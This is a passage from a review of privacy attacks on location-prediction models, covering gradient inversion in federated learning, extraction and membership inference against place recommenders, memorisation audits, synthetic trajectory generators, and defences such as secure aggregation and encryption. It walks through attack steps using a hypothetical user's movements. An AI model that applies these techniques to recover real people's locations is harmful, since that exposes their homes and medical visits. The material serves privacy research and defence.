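Both attacks weaken as the model converges. In round 1, ST-GIA has no earlier estimate to start from and only one recovery to average, so its lead over DLG probably comes from moving points to roads. This roughly halved the failures on the New York data and doubled the successes on Gowalla. By round 50, the lead had shrunk from 28.1 percentage points to 3.4 on Gowalla but had grown from 11.4 to 15.6 on the New York data.

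The Gowalla figures may come from very few attempts. Five of the six success rates for ST-GIA match 18, 17, 10, 8 and 6 out of 32, truncated to one decimal place. If there were only 32 attempts per round, the margin of error on the 56.2% would be about 17 percentage points either way, and ST-GIA's lead over DLG in round 50 would be a single location.

In tests of each step's contribution, starting from the previous round's estimate raised the success rate by at least 20% compared with a random start. Moving points to roads also raised it substantially, but made the search take longer because the move sometimes undid part of the search's progress. Averaging helped less than the other two steps.

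### The limit of 200 steps

Zheng and colleagues compared ST-GIA with five attacks from work on images and text. The least successful was InvGrad, which matches gradients by cosine distance. It succeeded 3.1% of the time in round 1 on the New York data and never on Gowalla. Yet Bakopoulou and colleagues used cosine distance successfully on their campus data.

The main difference was how long the searches ran. Zheng and colleagues stopped every search after 200 steps, though they report that InvGrad often needed more than 20,000 to become reasonably accurate. Bakopoulou and colleagues allowed 400,000 and stopped earlier only if the location had not changed for ten steps. Even their example that came within 20 metres took 500 steps, more than the other study allowed. Their problem was also easier, because they searched for a single point in a small network, while ST-GIA searches for a series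 of points in an LSTM. InvGrad also includes a penalty designed to remove noise from images, which may have put it at a further disadvantage.

Zheng and colleagues argue that squared distance suits location data because it is the natural measure of how far apart two places are. But the search compares two gradients, which are long lists of numbers, rather than two places. Cosine matching was slow in their results, but it might have succeeded with more time, and a server that has stored an update can run the search for days.

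The 200-step limit may also explain why the starting point mattered so much, because a search that starts far from the true location may stop before reaching it. Bakopoulou and colleagues, who let their searches finish, saw no clear gain from starting at the previous round's estimate. Zheng and colleagues themselves found that the search moved towards the true location from any starting point. The previous estimate therefore mainly saves time for an attacker who can let the search finish.

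### Buses and check-ins

The New York dataset almost certainly records buses. The first ST-GIA paper reports numbers of "users" and "check-ins", but links to a file of New York transport statistics. In a follow-up, *Extracting Spatiotemporal Data from Gradients with Large Language Models*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) state that the data "captures bus trajectories" and that these are more regular because buses follow established routes. The 1,064 users are therefore probably vehicles. New York's transport authority, the MTA, has published records of this kind in its *Archived Bus Time Data*, each giving the time, position, route and next stop of a single bus.

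A bus is an unusually easy target because it is always on a road, and moving an estimate to the nearest road can only rule out wrong answers. Ines spends most of her day inside buildings, so the same step would move a perfect estimate of her clinic into the street outside. That error makes no difference in a 500-metre test, but it could matter to someone trying to distinguish the clinic from the office across the road. Bus routes also don't reveal anyone's home or medical appointments, so the 89.5% is evidence about the method, not about the privacy of people who carry phones.

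In round 1, the road step appears to have helped on Gowalla too, even though its records come from people rather than buses. The bigger advantage of bus data may be that a bus moves only a little further along its route in ten minutes, so the previous estimate remains a good place to start. This would fit the way ST-GIA's lead lasted on the New York data and faded on Gowalla.

It is also unclear how check-ins yielded points ten minutes apart. The version of Gowalla used in the study averages 62 check-ins per user, and the Tokyo data averages 195 over about ten months. Getting regular ten-minute steps from such sparse records would require selecting rare bursts of check-ins or filling in positions between them. Bursts can include places a person never entered, and filled-in positions are easier to guess than real ones. Neither kind of data would show how well the attack works on an ordinary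 phone trace.

### What a 500-metre error hides

A circle with a radius of 500 metres covers about 0.79 square kilometres, or a quarter of the campus that Bakopoulou and colleagues studied. Suppose Ines's city covers 60 square kilometres, so its 3,000 places average 50 per square kilometre. A recovery that just meets the test leaves about 39 possible places, and more in the city centre. It can distinguish the clinic from her office, which is 1 km away, but not from the pharmacy next door.

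The server can narrow down a location by combining updates from repeated visits. If it estimates the location of Ines's home on 14 nights, with independent errors of about 500 metres, averaging the estimates should reduce the error to about 500 ÷ √14, or 134 metres. Her home is therefore easier to find than somewhere she goes once.

The success rate also gives every point the same weight. At ten-minute intervals, a Tuesday with 14 hours at home, seven at work and three at the clinic produces 84, 42 and 18 points. An attack that found all her home and office points but missed the clinic would score 87.5%, close to ST-GIA's best result. Finding only the clinic points would score 12.5%, despite revealing the most sensitive part of her day. Scoring each distinct place separately would show this difference.

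A comparison with simple guesses would help too. Ines changes places only three times that day, so guessing that she is still where she was ten minutes ago would usually be right. ST-GIA uses its own earlier estimates in much the same way, so some of its successes in later rounds, when the gradient reveals less, may come from people and buses that have barely moved. The round 1 results are more convincing evidence that the gradient leaks location, because the attack had no earlier estimate to repeat.

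### Candidates from a language model

The follow-up tries to make up for the weaker gradients of later rounds by predicting where the person would go next. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 up to 40 recovered locations from the longer history, plus the five most recent, and asked for five candidates for the next location. They then moved the result of the gradient search to the nearest candidate instead of the nearest road. They also replaced plain averaging with a method that discards outliers by averaging only the recovered trajectories that resemble each other most.

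This version reports the average distance between the recovered and true locations, apparently in metres.

| Round | New York, ST-GIA | New York, with GPT-3.5 | Gowalla, ST-GIA | Gowalla, with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17 | 22 | 22 |
| 10 | 65 | 61 | 107 | 94 |
| 30 | 569 | 537 | 751 | 664 |
| 50 | 1,563 | 959 | 1,693 | 1,247 |

The language model made no difference in round 1, when it had no history to use. By round 50, the new version had reduced the error by 39% on the New York data and 26% on Gowalla, but the average error was still around a kilometre, too large to identify a building. The attack that Tian and colleagues ran on radio maps remained much more effective late in training, because each gradient in that setting belongs to a known square on the map.

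The follow-up's distances for round 1 do not fit the success rates in the first paper, where 43.8% of ST-GIA's recoveries on Gowalla missed by at least 500 metres. Even if all the others had been exact, the average error would be at least 0.438 × 500 = 219 metres, about ten times the 22 metres in the follow-up. InvGrad never came within 500 metres on Gowalla in the first paper, yet its average error in round 1 of the follow-up is 201 metres. The two papers must have used different runs, settings or ways of measuring, and the follow-up does not explain the change. Its distances are useful for comparing attacks, but they are poor evidence that a server could locate a real phone to within 20 metres.

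GPT-4o was no better than GPT-3.5 at supplying candidates. The researchers suggest this was because they reused prompts written for GPT-3.5. Both models are now well out of date, so the experiment is little guide to what a current one could add. The choice of training data mattered more. A conventional predictor trained on the same bus data improved the attack more than one trained on movements from a mobile app, and predictors trained on other data sometimes made the results worse. A real server would already have a predictor trained on the right people, because their phones are helping to build it.

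Choosing from a list of predicted candidates can make the attack miss unusual visits. The first time Ines goes to her clinic, the list might contain her home, her office, a gym and two cafés. If the gradient search ends 100 metres from the clinic, the attack then moves the result to the closest of the five, perhaps her office a kilometre away. These predictions are most reliable for routine visits, but a first visit to a clinic may be what someone most wants to hide.

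### Recovering the earlier points

*Enhancing Trajectory Recovery from Gradients via Mobility Prior*, by Zhang, Fan and colleagues, used knowledge of movement to attack recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM. It predates the first ST-GIA paper, which describes its own attack as the first such attempt on location data. Zhang, Fan and colleagues found that DLG had limited success against models of vehicle trajectories, and proposed three additions. First, the attacker uses knowledge of likely inputs and answers to search for a better initial guess. Second, a penalty based on speed limits keeps the recovered path from becoming too long or too short. Third, a neural network trained to recognise realistic trajectories steers the search towards a plausible shape.

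A speed penalty can be as simple as this:

penalty = Σᵢ max(0, dᵢ − v · Δt)²

where dᵢ is the distance between two recovered points in a row, v is the highest plausible speed and Δt is the time between them. Suppose one estimate puts Ines at her office and the next, ten minutes later, puts her 8 km west of her home. She would have had to travel 12 km at 72 km/h. With a limit of 50 km/h, the most she could cover is about 8.3 km, so the search has to move at least one of the points.

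Zhang and colleagues explain that the start of a trajectory is the hardest part to recover because a recurrent network gradually loses information about its earlier inputs, so they have less influence on the gradient. If that influence fell by 30% with each step, a point ten steps back would have less than 3% of the influence of the latest one. Knowledge of movement patterns helps most with these early points, since it can link them to later ones that are easier to recover. The journal version, *Enhancing Trajectory Recovery From Gradients via Mobility Prior Knowledge* (2023), reports that the attack performs well on three datasets against models that predict a vehicle's destination.

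A server that sees many rounds can also use earlier updates to recover older points. If the phone's training data moves forward one point at a time, the oldest point in the current update was the newest in an earlier one, when it left a stronger trace. An attacker should therefore give more weight to the recoveries in which a point was recent, whereas ST-GIA weights them all equally. The paper compares ST-GIA only with attacks developed for other kinds of data, so it is not clear whether a weighted or a plain average would recover more of a person's day.

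### Batches, local steps and place numbers

For a single trajectory, the search has far more gradients than unknowns. Ten points and the next location add up to 22 unknown coordinates, while an LSTM with three inputs and 64 hidden units has 17,408 weights and biases, each with its own gradient. A batch of 32 trajectories has 704 unknown coordinates, still far fewer than the number of gradients. But the phone sends only the average gradients over the batch, so many wrong combinations of trajectories may fit them almost as well as the true one. The information about movement that ST-GIA uses could rule some of these out, but its published results do not separate large batches from small ones.

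A different problem arises when the phone takes several local steps. Zheng and colleagues describe their system as federated averaging, but in their formulas the phone takes one step and the server matches one gradient. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) criticises such simplifications across the field, where many successful attacks depend on simplified models or idealised training.

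Newer attacks are reducing the protection that Guo and colleagues found in local training. When a client takes several local training steps, the server knows the starting and final weights but not the path between them. Earlier attacks estimate one gradient on that path and treat it as representative. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, fit a curve between the two sets of weights and combine the gradients at several points on it. On two image datasets, this reconstructed the private images more faithfully than the strongest earlier method of the same type. The mathematics does not require image data, but the attack would still need to be tested on a trajectory model.

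*TS-Inverse* (Meijer, 2025) also uses background knowledge. It attacks models that forecast time series such as household energy use, and favours reconstructions with regular cycles and smooth trends. Its error was between a tenth and half that of existing attacks. Human movement has strong daily and weekly cycles, so the same idea could help recover Ines's Tuesday appointments. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists recovery from large batches and leakage that builds up over many rounds among the newer directions in this research. Independent researchers do not appear to have repeated the ST-GIA experiments on dense traces from people's phones.

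The search in ST-GIA adjusts a guess in small steps, so it no longer works as described if the model takes place numbers instead of coordinates. There is nothing halfway between place 1540 and place 2871. But the server may not need to search, because the changed rows of the embedding table already reveal the places. *GOF-TTE* (2022) presents a federated system for estimating travel times that has the same weakness, because it gives each road segment its own embedding. For two drivers in Xi'an, the 500 segments whose embeddings changed most overlapped by 52.6% and 83.5% with the roads they had used.

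One such update reveals a set of places without their order, but frequent updates can reveal the order too. Suppose Ines's phone trains every hour on only the places she visited in that hour. On Tuesday morning the changed rows include 1540, in the afternoon 2871, and in the evening 212. The server can reconstruct her trajectory to the hour from these updates, without gradient inversion or road data.

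## What the trained model remembers about its users

Even if an operator deletes every update right after averaging it, the movements behind those updates still shape the finished model. Every participating phone receives a copy of that model. Someone who extracts the file from their own phone can run it as often as they like and see the score it gives each place. If the operator keeps the final version on its own servers, outsiders may still be able to send it queries. *Where Have You Been?* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes another case, in which a company deletes its location records when their retention period ends but keeps the model. An employee could then use the model to recover some of the deleted records.

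Cai and colleagues built four attacks on place recommenders. One finds a user's most visited place, and another extracts a sequence of visits. The other two, called membership inference attacks, test whether a single visit or a whole trajectory was in the training data. All four assume the attacker can enter a particular user's ID number and see the model's score for every place. An ordinary app shows only a short ranked list, and the researchers left attacks on such limited output to future work.

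Their data came from Foursquare and Gowalla check-ins in New York. They removed users and places with fewer than ten check-ins and split each person's history into days. The resulting Foursquare dataset had 1,070 users, 17,700 one-day trajectories and 4,556 places, and the Gowalla dataset had 1,419 users, 7,256 trajectories and 2,559 places. They attacked three models, which differed considerably in accuracy.

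| Model | Foursquare, top-1 | Foursquare, top-10 | Gowalla, top-1 | Gowalla, top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GETNext, a transformer | 34% | 71% | 16% | 48% |
| LSTPM, built from LSTMs | 25% | 67% | 15% | 39% |
| A plain recurrent network | 24% | 68% | 10% | 26% |

### Extracting places and sequences

To find Ines's most visited place, the attacker enters her user number, sets the time to noon and picks a random place as her current location. It records the scores for all possible next places, repeats this with 50 random starting places, and averages the results. Each starting place affects the scores differently, but the user number affects them in much the same way every time. With three queries, the scores might look like this:

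| Random starting place | Ines's office | Her clinic | A railway station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 3.1 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Gym | 3.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Supermarket | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Average | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The station scores highest after the museum, perhaps because it is next door, but the office has the highest average.

Cai and colleagues first tried random queries on ten users. The model predicted the user's most visited place 32.5% of the time, although that place made up only 18.7% of those users' data. Against GETNext on the Foursquare data, the full attack placed the user's most visited place among its top guesses about 30% of the time, compared with about 0.04% for random guessing. Guessing the city's busiest places for everyone would be a tougher baseline, since some people's most visited place is a popular one. Queries set at noon worked better than those at most other times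 because people mainly check in during the day.

Extracting a sequence requires one place that the user is known to have visited. In a city of 3,000 places, there are 27 billion ways to add three more stops, too many to score one by one. The attacker therefore uses beam search, which extends the most probable partial sequences by one place at a time and drops the rest. Cai and colleagues kept 50 at each step. If the attacker keeps only two, the search for Ines's Tuesday might run like this:

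1. Starting from her home, the model gives the office a probability of 0.6 and the gym 0.2. The attacker keeps both.
2. The best extensions are home, office, home (0.30), then home, office, clinic (0.18), then home, gym, home (0.16). The attacker keeps the top two.
3. After the clinic, the model gives her home a probability of 0.9, which brings that sequence to 0.162. The likeliest continuation of home, office, home has a probability of 0.4, which brings it to 0.12.

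The attacker ends up with her whole Tuesday. Keeping only the single best sequence would have lost the clinic at step 2.

An extraction counted as correct only if it exactly matched a sequence in the user's training data. Shorter sequences were easier to extract, because each step adds a chance of error and weakens the influence of the known starting place. More training also helped this attack, since an overfitted model is more likely to reproduce exact sequences. The attack on the most visited place worked best around the point where the model converged, because it depends on a person's general habits and an overfitted model responds less predictably to random queries.

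Correctly extracting a day of someone's movements does not prove that the model memorised that day. If Ines goes to the clinic every Tuesday, a model trained on all her Tuesdays but one could still produce the missing one. To learn whether a specific record affected the model, the attacker has to compare the model with others trained without that record.

### Testing for a single visit

Both membership attacks make this comparison, using a method called the likelihood-ratio attack. To test whether Ines's visit to the clinic was in the training data, the attacker takes four steps:

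1. It gathers similar check-in data and trains 64 shadow models with the visit included and 64 without it.
2. It reads off the probability p that each shadow model gives the visit, and rescales it as ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The rescaled scores in each group roughly follow a bell curve.
3. It puts the same query to the real model and gets a score s.
4. It checks which of the two curves fits s better.

If the scores have mean μ and variance σ² in each group, the ratio is

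Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ²_in) ÷ N(s; μ_out, σ²_out)

where N is the height of the bell curve at s. Suppose the models trained with the visit average −1, those trained without it average −3, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. The real model gives the visit a probability of 0.18, which rescales to −1.5. Λ is then about 55, so this score is 55 times as likely if the visit was in the training data.

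The factor of 55 multiplies the odds the attacker already gave to the visit, so the resulting probability depends on that earlier estimate. If the attacker had no other reason to suspect Ines, and only one person in a hundred goes to the clinic, the probability rises from 1% to about 36%. If the attacker already put it at 50%, it rises to about 98%.

The attacker also has to invent a plausible query, because it does not know where Ines was before the clinic or when she went. Cai and colleagues combined ten random previous places with ten times of day. They averaged the model's confidence across the ten places at each time, then kept the highest average. If the clinic averages 0.02 at nine in the morning and 0.18 at three in the afternoon, the attacker uses 0.18.

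To test whether a whole trajectory was in the training data, the attacker enters it unchanged and averages the model's confidence over every step. The attacker must already know the trajectory, so a positive result reveals little about where the person went. Cai and colleagues suggest using this attack to audit a model against a worst-case adversary.

Both attacks clearly beat random guessing on both datasets, and testing a single visit was more accurate than testing a trajectory. More accurate recommenders generally leaked more, though the plain recurrent network was sometimes more vulnerable to membership tests than the two more accurate models.

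The researchers tested equal numbers of real and false examples, which is much easier for the attacker than searching a whole city. Suppose Ines has visited 20 of 3,000 places, and the attacker tests all of them with a false positive rate of 10%, one of the rates used in the paper. The attack would wrongly flag 298 places. Even if it caught all 20 real ones, only about 6% of the flagged places would be correct. The attack is therefore more useful for checking a specific suspicion than for reconstructing a person's history from nothing.

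### Measuring memorisation in mobility data

In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck set out to measure how much of each person's trajectory a model retains. The standard measure, exposure, comes from research on language models. A researcher plants a secret in the training text, such as a sentence with a random ID number. After training, the researcher ranks the secret against all the other possible numbers by the probability the model gives them:

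exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret)

With 10,000 candidates, a secret in first place has an exposure of 13.3, and one halfway down has an exposure of 1.

This works for ID numbers because a language model doesn't need them to predict other text, so an unusually high probability is good evidence of memorisation. Ines's commute is also private, but a next-location model has to learn from it. Random alternatives are also too easy to beat, because they would move Ines across the city every half hour, and any competent model would rank her real day above them without having seen it. Finally, a planted secret produces one score for the whole model, but every trajectory in mobility data belongs to someone. When the auditors tried the standard method, its scores did not consistently match how strongly the models had memorised real people's trajectories.

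Their own method compares Ines with people who move as she does in other parts of the city. It first reduces her trajectory to its movements: 4 km east, 1 km north, then 4 km west and 1 km south. A clustering algorithm then groups trajectories with similar movements. One trajectory from each group goes into the training data, and the rest are held out as references. If there are fewer than 100 references, the method adds more from neighbouring groups. A model that had learned only how people move should treat her trajectory and the references about the same.

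The auditors also checked for two other kinds of memorisation. To see whether a model had linked someone's home to their workplace, they used references from people who live in a similar area and travel a similar distance. To see whether it had retained a particular four-hour stretch, they altered that part of the trajectory by reordering the places, substituting the same hours from another day, or making the person stay in one place.

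They then scored each training trajectory T against its references:

preference = (rank of T by model likelihood) ÷ (number of references)

magnitude = L(T) − (average of L over the references)

L is higher for trajectories to which the model assigns a higher probability. If Ines's trajectory ranks fifth against 100 references, her preference is 0.05, which is a sign of memorisation. Without memorisation, preferences should be spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1.

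The paper also reports exposure, which by its own formulas equals −log₂(preference), so the two measures contain the same information. A trajectory ranked fifth out of 100 has an exposure of 4.3. The paper nevertheless argues that preference is easier to compare between people, because the reference sets vary in size from 100 to 144,891. Magnitude does add information, because it shows how far ahead of the references a trajectory is.

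### What the audit found

The audit covered YJMob100K and the mobile network records from Shanghai and Shenzhen, all divided into three-day trajectories with half-hour steps. The table shows the results for a simple LSTM. If the model treated training trajectories like any others, about 10% would have a preference in the lowest tenth.

| Dataset | Trajectories used for training | Top-1 accuracy | Share with preference in the lowest tenth | Share with positive magnitude |
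|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 2,000 of 398,440 | 89.7% | 67% | 99.4% |
| Shanghai | 2,000 of 22,993 | 73.2% | 21.8% | 87.1% |
| YJMob100K | 2,000 of 303,779 | 18.2% | 88.9% | 99.95% |

According to the paper's introduction, up to 85% of training trajectories show strong signs of memorisation in some settings. The YJMob100K result is the closest match to that figure, and the Shanghai result is only about a quarter as high. The YJMob100K model was trained on 2,000 trajectories, less than 1% of those available. The filtered dataset covers 30,785 grid squares, so many squares would have little or no training data. Reference trajectories often pass through such squares, which alone would make the model rank them below the trajectories it trained on. A company would probably train on far more people, and the audit does not measure how that would change the share.

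Ordinary overfitting does not explain the results, because the model's error on unseen data was still falling when training stopped. Smaller or less accurate models were not reliably safer. On the Shenzhen data, the average preference ranged from 0.05 for Graph-Flashback to 0.32 for LSTPM. Graph-Flashback represents each place with only ten numbers and had a top-1 accuracy of 32%. Even a Markov chain, which predicts the next place from the last two, averaged 0.25.

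The simple LSTM showed weaker memorisation of home and work pairs and very little of four-hour stretches, for which most preferences were between 0.6 and 1. The test on four-hour stretches may understate memorisation, because some of the altered versions keep the person in one place for all four hours. This is easy to predict whatever the model has memorised, so these versions can outrank the real trajectory.

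Kouam and colleagues then tested whether memorised trajectories are easier to extract. In one test, the attacker knows the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a trajectory and uses beam search to continue it to 72 hours. In the other, the attacker knows the person's home and looks for their workplace. On the Shanghai data, trajectories with higher magnitudes were easier to recover in both tests. The link was weaker on the other data, and for workplaces it sometimes almost disappeared. The scores depend on how highly the true answer ranked, so they do not measure the share of people whose movements an attacker would recover.

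Part of this link may come from routine. Someone who only goes between home and work is easy to predict, whether or not the model memorised them. The auditors also made the data more regular by filling gaps at night with each person's inferred home and gaps in office hours with their inferred workplace. Running the same searches on people left out of training would show how much of the success depends on memorisation.

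### Routines and rare visits

The two studies seem to disagree about who is most at risk. Cai and colleagues found that membership tests worked best on places with few visitors or few check-ins nearby, and on users with few check-ins and short trajectories. Kouam and colleagues found the strongest memorisation among people who stay in one place for long periods and keep returning to the same few locations. In the Shenzhen data, they classed 9.5% of people as "routiners", most of whom had preferences below 0.1. People who often explored new places were memorised much less.

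The difference comes largely from what each study compared. A membership test measures how much one record changes the model. The Foursquare users averaged between 16 and 17 daily trajectories each, so removing one of Ines's commutes would leave many others from which the model could learn the same pattern. But if she was one of the few people to check in at the clinic, removing that visit could change the model's predictions considerably.

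The audit compares a person's trajectory with those of other people. Most people contributed at most one trajectory to the model's training data, but that trajectory covers three days. If Ines goes from home to the office on all three, her single trajectory trains the model on the same route three times. Her route then scores well above similar routes in other districts.

The studies agree on sequence extraction, which Cai and colleagues found easier for users who had visited fewer different places. An attacker can therefore reconstruct the days of people with regular routines more easily, while unusual visits are more exposed to an attacker who wants to confirm a suspicion. Ines could be vulnerable to both, since an attacker might reconstruct her commute or confirm that she went to the clinic. Visits to the rarest places may be at even greater risk, but Cai and colleagues had filtered those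 places out.

Memorisation was strongest, however, in YJMob100K, the dataset where people's movements were the most varied, so routine does not explain the differences between datasets. Kouam and colleagues suggest that this dataset had few recurring patterns for the model to learn, so it memorised individual trajectories instead.

### Synthetic trajectories

Some researchers train models to generate artificial trajectories, which a company could publish in place of its customers' real ones. The artificial trajectories can still expose people if the generator copies its training data. In *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation*, Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues (2026) reviewed representative generators and found that most of the papers that introduced them had not tested any privacy attacks. None had tried membership inference, so Bouras and colleagues ran it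 on four generators.

The attacker had full access to each model. Two of the generators train alongside a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real trajectories from artificial ones. For these, the attacker scored each trajectory by the discriminator's confidence that it was real. The other two are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. For these, the score was how accurately the model predicted the noise added to a trajectory. Each result is the probability that a randomly chosen training trajectory scores higher than one from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

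| Generator | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MoveSim | GeoLife | 0.700 |
| LSTM-TrajGAN | Foursquare, New York | 0.503 |
| DiffTraj | Taxis in Chengdu | 0.501 |
| Diff-RNTraj | Taxis in Chengdu | 0.495 |

Only MoveSim leaked measurably. It was also the only generator trained on GeoLife, which has just 182 users, so the result may be due as much to the data as to the model's design. A score near 0.5 shows that one attack failed, but a stronger attack might succeed.

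LSTM-TrajGAN did far worse in a different test. It creates each artificial trajectory by altering a real one, so it can expose the people whose trajectories it alters as well as those it trained on. Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators*, tested whether an attacker could tell that a known trajectory was among those altered. The attacker finds the published trajectory most similar to the known one and answers yes if the two are close enough. On Foursquare data from New York, the attacker was right 88.3% of the time using location alone and 98.5% with details such as the type of venue. When the attacker had only a quarter of the person's visits, the location-based attack was right about 84% of the time.

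The original evidence that LSTM-TrajGAN protects privacy came from a program trained only on real trajectories to match them to users. Its accuracy was 94% on real data and 46% on altered data. When Cherigui and colleagues trained the program on altered trajectories, its accuracy was 76%.

When a model summarises a trajectory as a list of numbers, that list can also expose the trajectory. Companies may share these lists on the assumption that they hide the route. Han, Yang and colleagues trained a network to turn them back into routes on a road map (*Adversarial Reconstruction of Trajectories*). The start and end of a trip, which are often home and work, influenced the numbers most and were the easiest parts to recover.

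Researchers can also look for copying directly in a generator's output. In *diffGHOST*, Guépin, Cisse and colleagues (2026) divide an artificial trajectory's distance from the closest real one by its distance from the second closest, and call it memorised if the ratio is below a chosen threshold. An artificial trajectory 50 metres from Ines's Tuesday and 1 km from anyone else's has a ratio of 0.05, so the test would flag it. But if the data contains two of her Tuesdays, at 50 and 60 metres, the ratio is 0.83 and the test could miss the copy. The test would therefore be least reliable for people with regular routines, unless the two real trajectories had to come from different people.

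### Finished models from federated training

The recommenders, predictors and generators in these experiments were all trained on data held in one place. The closest evidence on mobility models trained without pooling data comes from Long and colleagues' attack on neighbours' models. But each of those models belonged to one person and was trained mainly on that person's check-ins. A global model averages updates from many phones over many rounds, which could dilute any one person's influence.

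Research on other kinds of data suggests that averaging reduces memorisation without eliminating it. *Res-MIA* (2026) describes a membership attack that needs only the outputs of the final global model and no shadow models. The attack worked considerably better than earlier ones of this type on a federated image classifier. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) compares language models trained with and without federated learning. Federated training generally reduced memorisation, but slightly increased it in one model, Llama 2 7B. Repeating text in the training data greatly increased memorisation at every model size. Repeated visits might have a similar effect in a location model.

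Some federated designs would also block the attacks of Cai and colleagues in their original form, because those attacks start by entering the target's user number. In PMF, the early federated system for next-location prediction, the part of the model specific to Ines stays on her phone, so nobody else can query the shared part as her. An attacker could instead enter her home and office, a combination that Golle and Partridge found is often unique. If hardly anyone else travels from place 212 to place 1540, the model's prediction of the next place on a Tuesday afternoon may depend largely on Ines's visits to the clinic. None of these studies tests how much of that information remains after averaging.

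## Hiding individual updates with secure aggregation, encryption and decoys

Most attacks on federated updates require access to the update from one particular phone. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that hides these individual updates from the server. Each phone scrambles its update, and the scrambling cancels out when the server adds all the updates together.

### Masks that cancel

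In the version of secure aggregation that Yang and colleagues use in a recommender, every pair of phones agrees on a random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own. The arithmetic wraps round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked number could stand for any value.

Suppose the limit is 100 and three phones each send one number from the row for Ines's clinic. Ines and Omar share the mask 58, Ines and Lena share 91, and Omar and Lena share 34.

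| Phone | True number | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 7 | 7 + 58 + 91 = 156 | 56 |
| Omar | 12 | 12 − 58 + 34 = −12 | 88 |
| Lena | 3 | 3 − 91 − 34 = −122 | 78 |
| Total | 22 | | 222, which wraps to 22 |

The server gets the correct total, but it can learn nothing about Ines's 7 from the 56 her phone sends. If Lena's phone lost its connection, her masks would not cancel. Phones therefore give one another pieces of the secrets behind their masks in advance, so that if enough phones remain, they can help the server remove the uncancelled masks. *Towards Sparse Federated Analytics* (Bagdasaryan, Gascón and colleagues, 2021) reports that an early protocol could handle about 1,000 phones in one sum, and that a later one can handle tens or even hundreds of thousands.

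With secure aggregation, an honest-but-curious server can no longer see which rows changed on Ines's phone, solve for her visits from two of her updates, or follow her from hour to hour. If the model uses coordinates, dividing the summed gradients gives the server a weighted average of everyone's locations, which reveals little about any one person in a large group.

Secure aggregation computes the exact sum of the updates, so the finished model is the same as it would have been without the protocol. Someone who can query the model can still extract sequences or test whether a visit was in the training data. Secure aggregation also does not protect systems such as DCLR, in which phones send their whole models to their neighbours.

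### A secret key that every user holds

Chai and colleagues proposed homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add numbers without decrypting them. Their system, FedMF, uses the Paillier scheme, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum:

E(a) · E(b) = E(a + b)

Training works as follows:

1. One user's device creates a public key for encrypting and a secret key for decrypting. The server gets only the public key, and all the users get both.
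2. The server encrypts the table of item embeddings and sends it out.
3. Each phone decrypts the table, trains on its own data, and returns an encrypted gradient.
4. The server applies the encrypted gradients to the encrypted table.

This scheme reveals less to the server than secure aggregation does, because after the first round the server has access to neither the sum nor the current model. Its weakness is that the secret key, which can decrypt every user's gradients, is stored on every user's phone. An employee of the operator could obtain the key by signing up as a user. Chai and colleagues assume that all users are honest, which is hard to defend for an app that anyone can install, and they leave users who collude with the server to future work.

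Encryption also hides only the numbers in a row, so if phones send just the rows for places they have trained on, the server still gets the list of places. Sending every row hides that list but takes longer. In Chai and colleagues' test with 610 users and 2,560 films, one pass through all the users took 335 seconds when phones sent only the rows for films they had rated, and 5,786 seconds when they sent every row. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of films, so one pass with the 79,812 squares in Park and colleagues' model would take about 50 hours. The server did about 95% of the work, so faster hardware would help.

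### Hiding which rows changed

Secure aggregation has the same problem with bandwidth. Masking turns every zero into a random number, so a phone cannot skip or compress the rows for places its owner never visited. Mai and colleagues studied Yelp, which is close to a place recommender because it lists local businesses. They calculated that with 93,386 businesses and a matrix factorisation model, each phone had to upload 47.81 MB per round. Their protocol, SecEmb, reduced this to 0.52 MB.

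SecEmb needs two servers that do not share what they receive. Ines's phone splits its update into two tables of random-looking numbers, which add up to zero everywhere except at the clinic. With a limit of 100 again, they might look like this:

| Place | Server A | Server B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | 31 | 69 | 0 |
| 640 | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| 905 | 14 | 86 | 0 |
| 1540 | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| 2871 | 40 | 67 | 7 |

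Neither server's column reveals on its own which place matters. Each server adds up its columns from all the phones before the two servers combine their totals.

Sending these columns in full would save nothing, so phones use function secret sharing, which sends a short key for each column from which the server can generate it. Doubling the number of places adds only one step to the key. Phones use similar keys to download the rows they need without revealing which ones, and they pad their lists to a fixed length so that the servers cannot count anyone's places.

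| Model and data | Items | Ordinary secure upload | SecEmb | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, MovieLens-100K | 1,682 | 0.86 MB | 0.17 MB | 5 times |
| Matrix factorisation, Yelp | 93,386 | 47.81 MB | 0.52 MB | 91 times |
| DeepFM, MovieLens-100K | 1,682 | 14.95 MB | 14.22 MB | 1.05 times |
| DeepFM, Yelp | 93,386 | 50.45 MB | 3.16 MB | 16 times |

DeepFM saves less because it includes a large neural network, and phones still have to send all of that network's weights. The reduction was greatest for two models that predict the next item in a sequence. Uploads shrank by a factor of over 2,300 when there were more than nine million Amazon products to choose from.

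A next-location model would benefit this much only if each phone changed few rows. A model that computes a probability for every place changes every row of its output weights, leaving no zeros to omit. Training against a small sample of unvisited places would avoid this. The two servers would also have to stay independent, because together they could read each person's places and updates.

### Decoy places and split updates

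A less resource-intensive option is to mix the visited places with decoys. Chai and colleagues suggest that phones could upload gradients for more items than the user has rated, but not for all of them. If the gradients are encrypted, the server cannot use the direction of each row to separate real places from decoys, but it can still identify which rows arrive.

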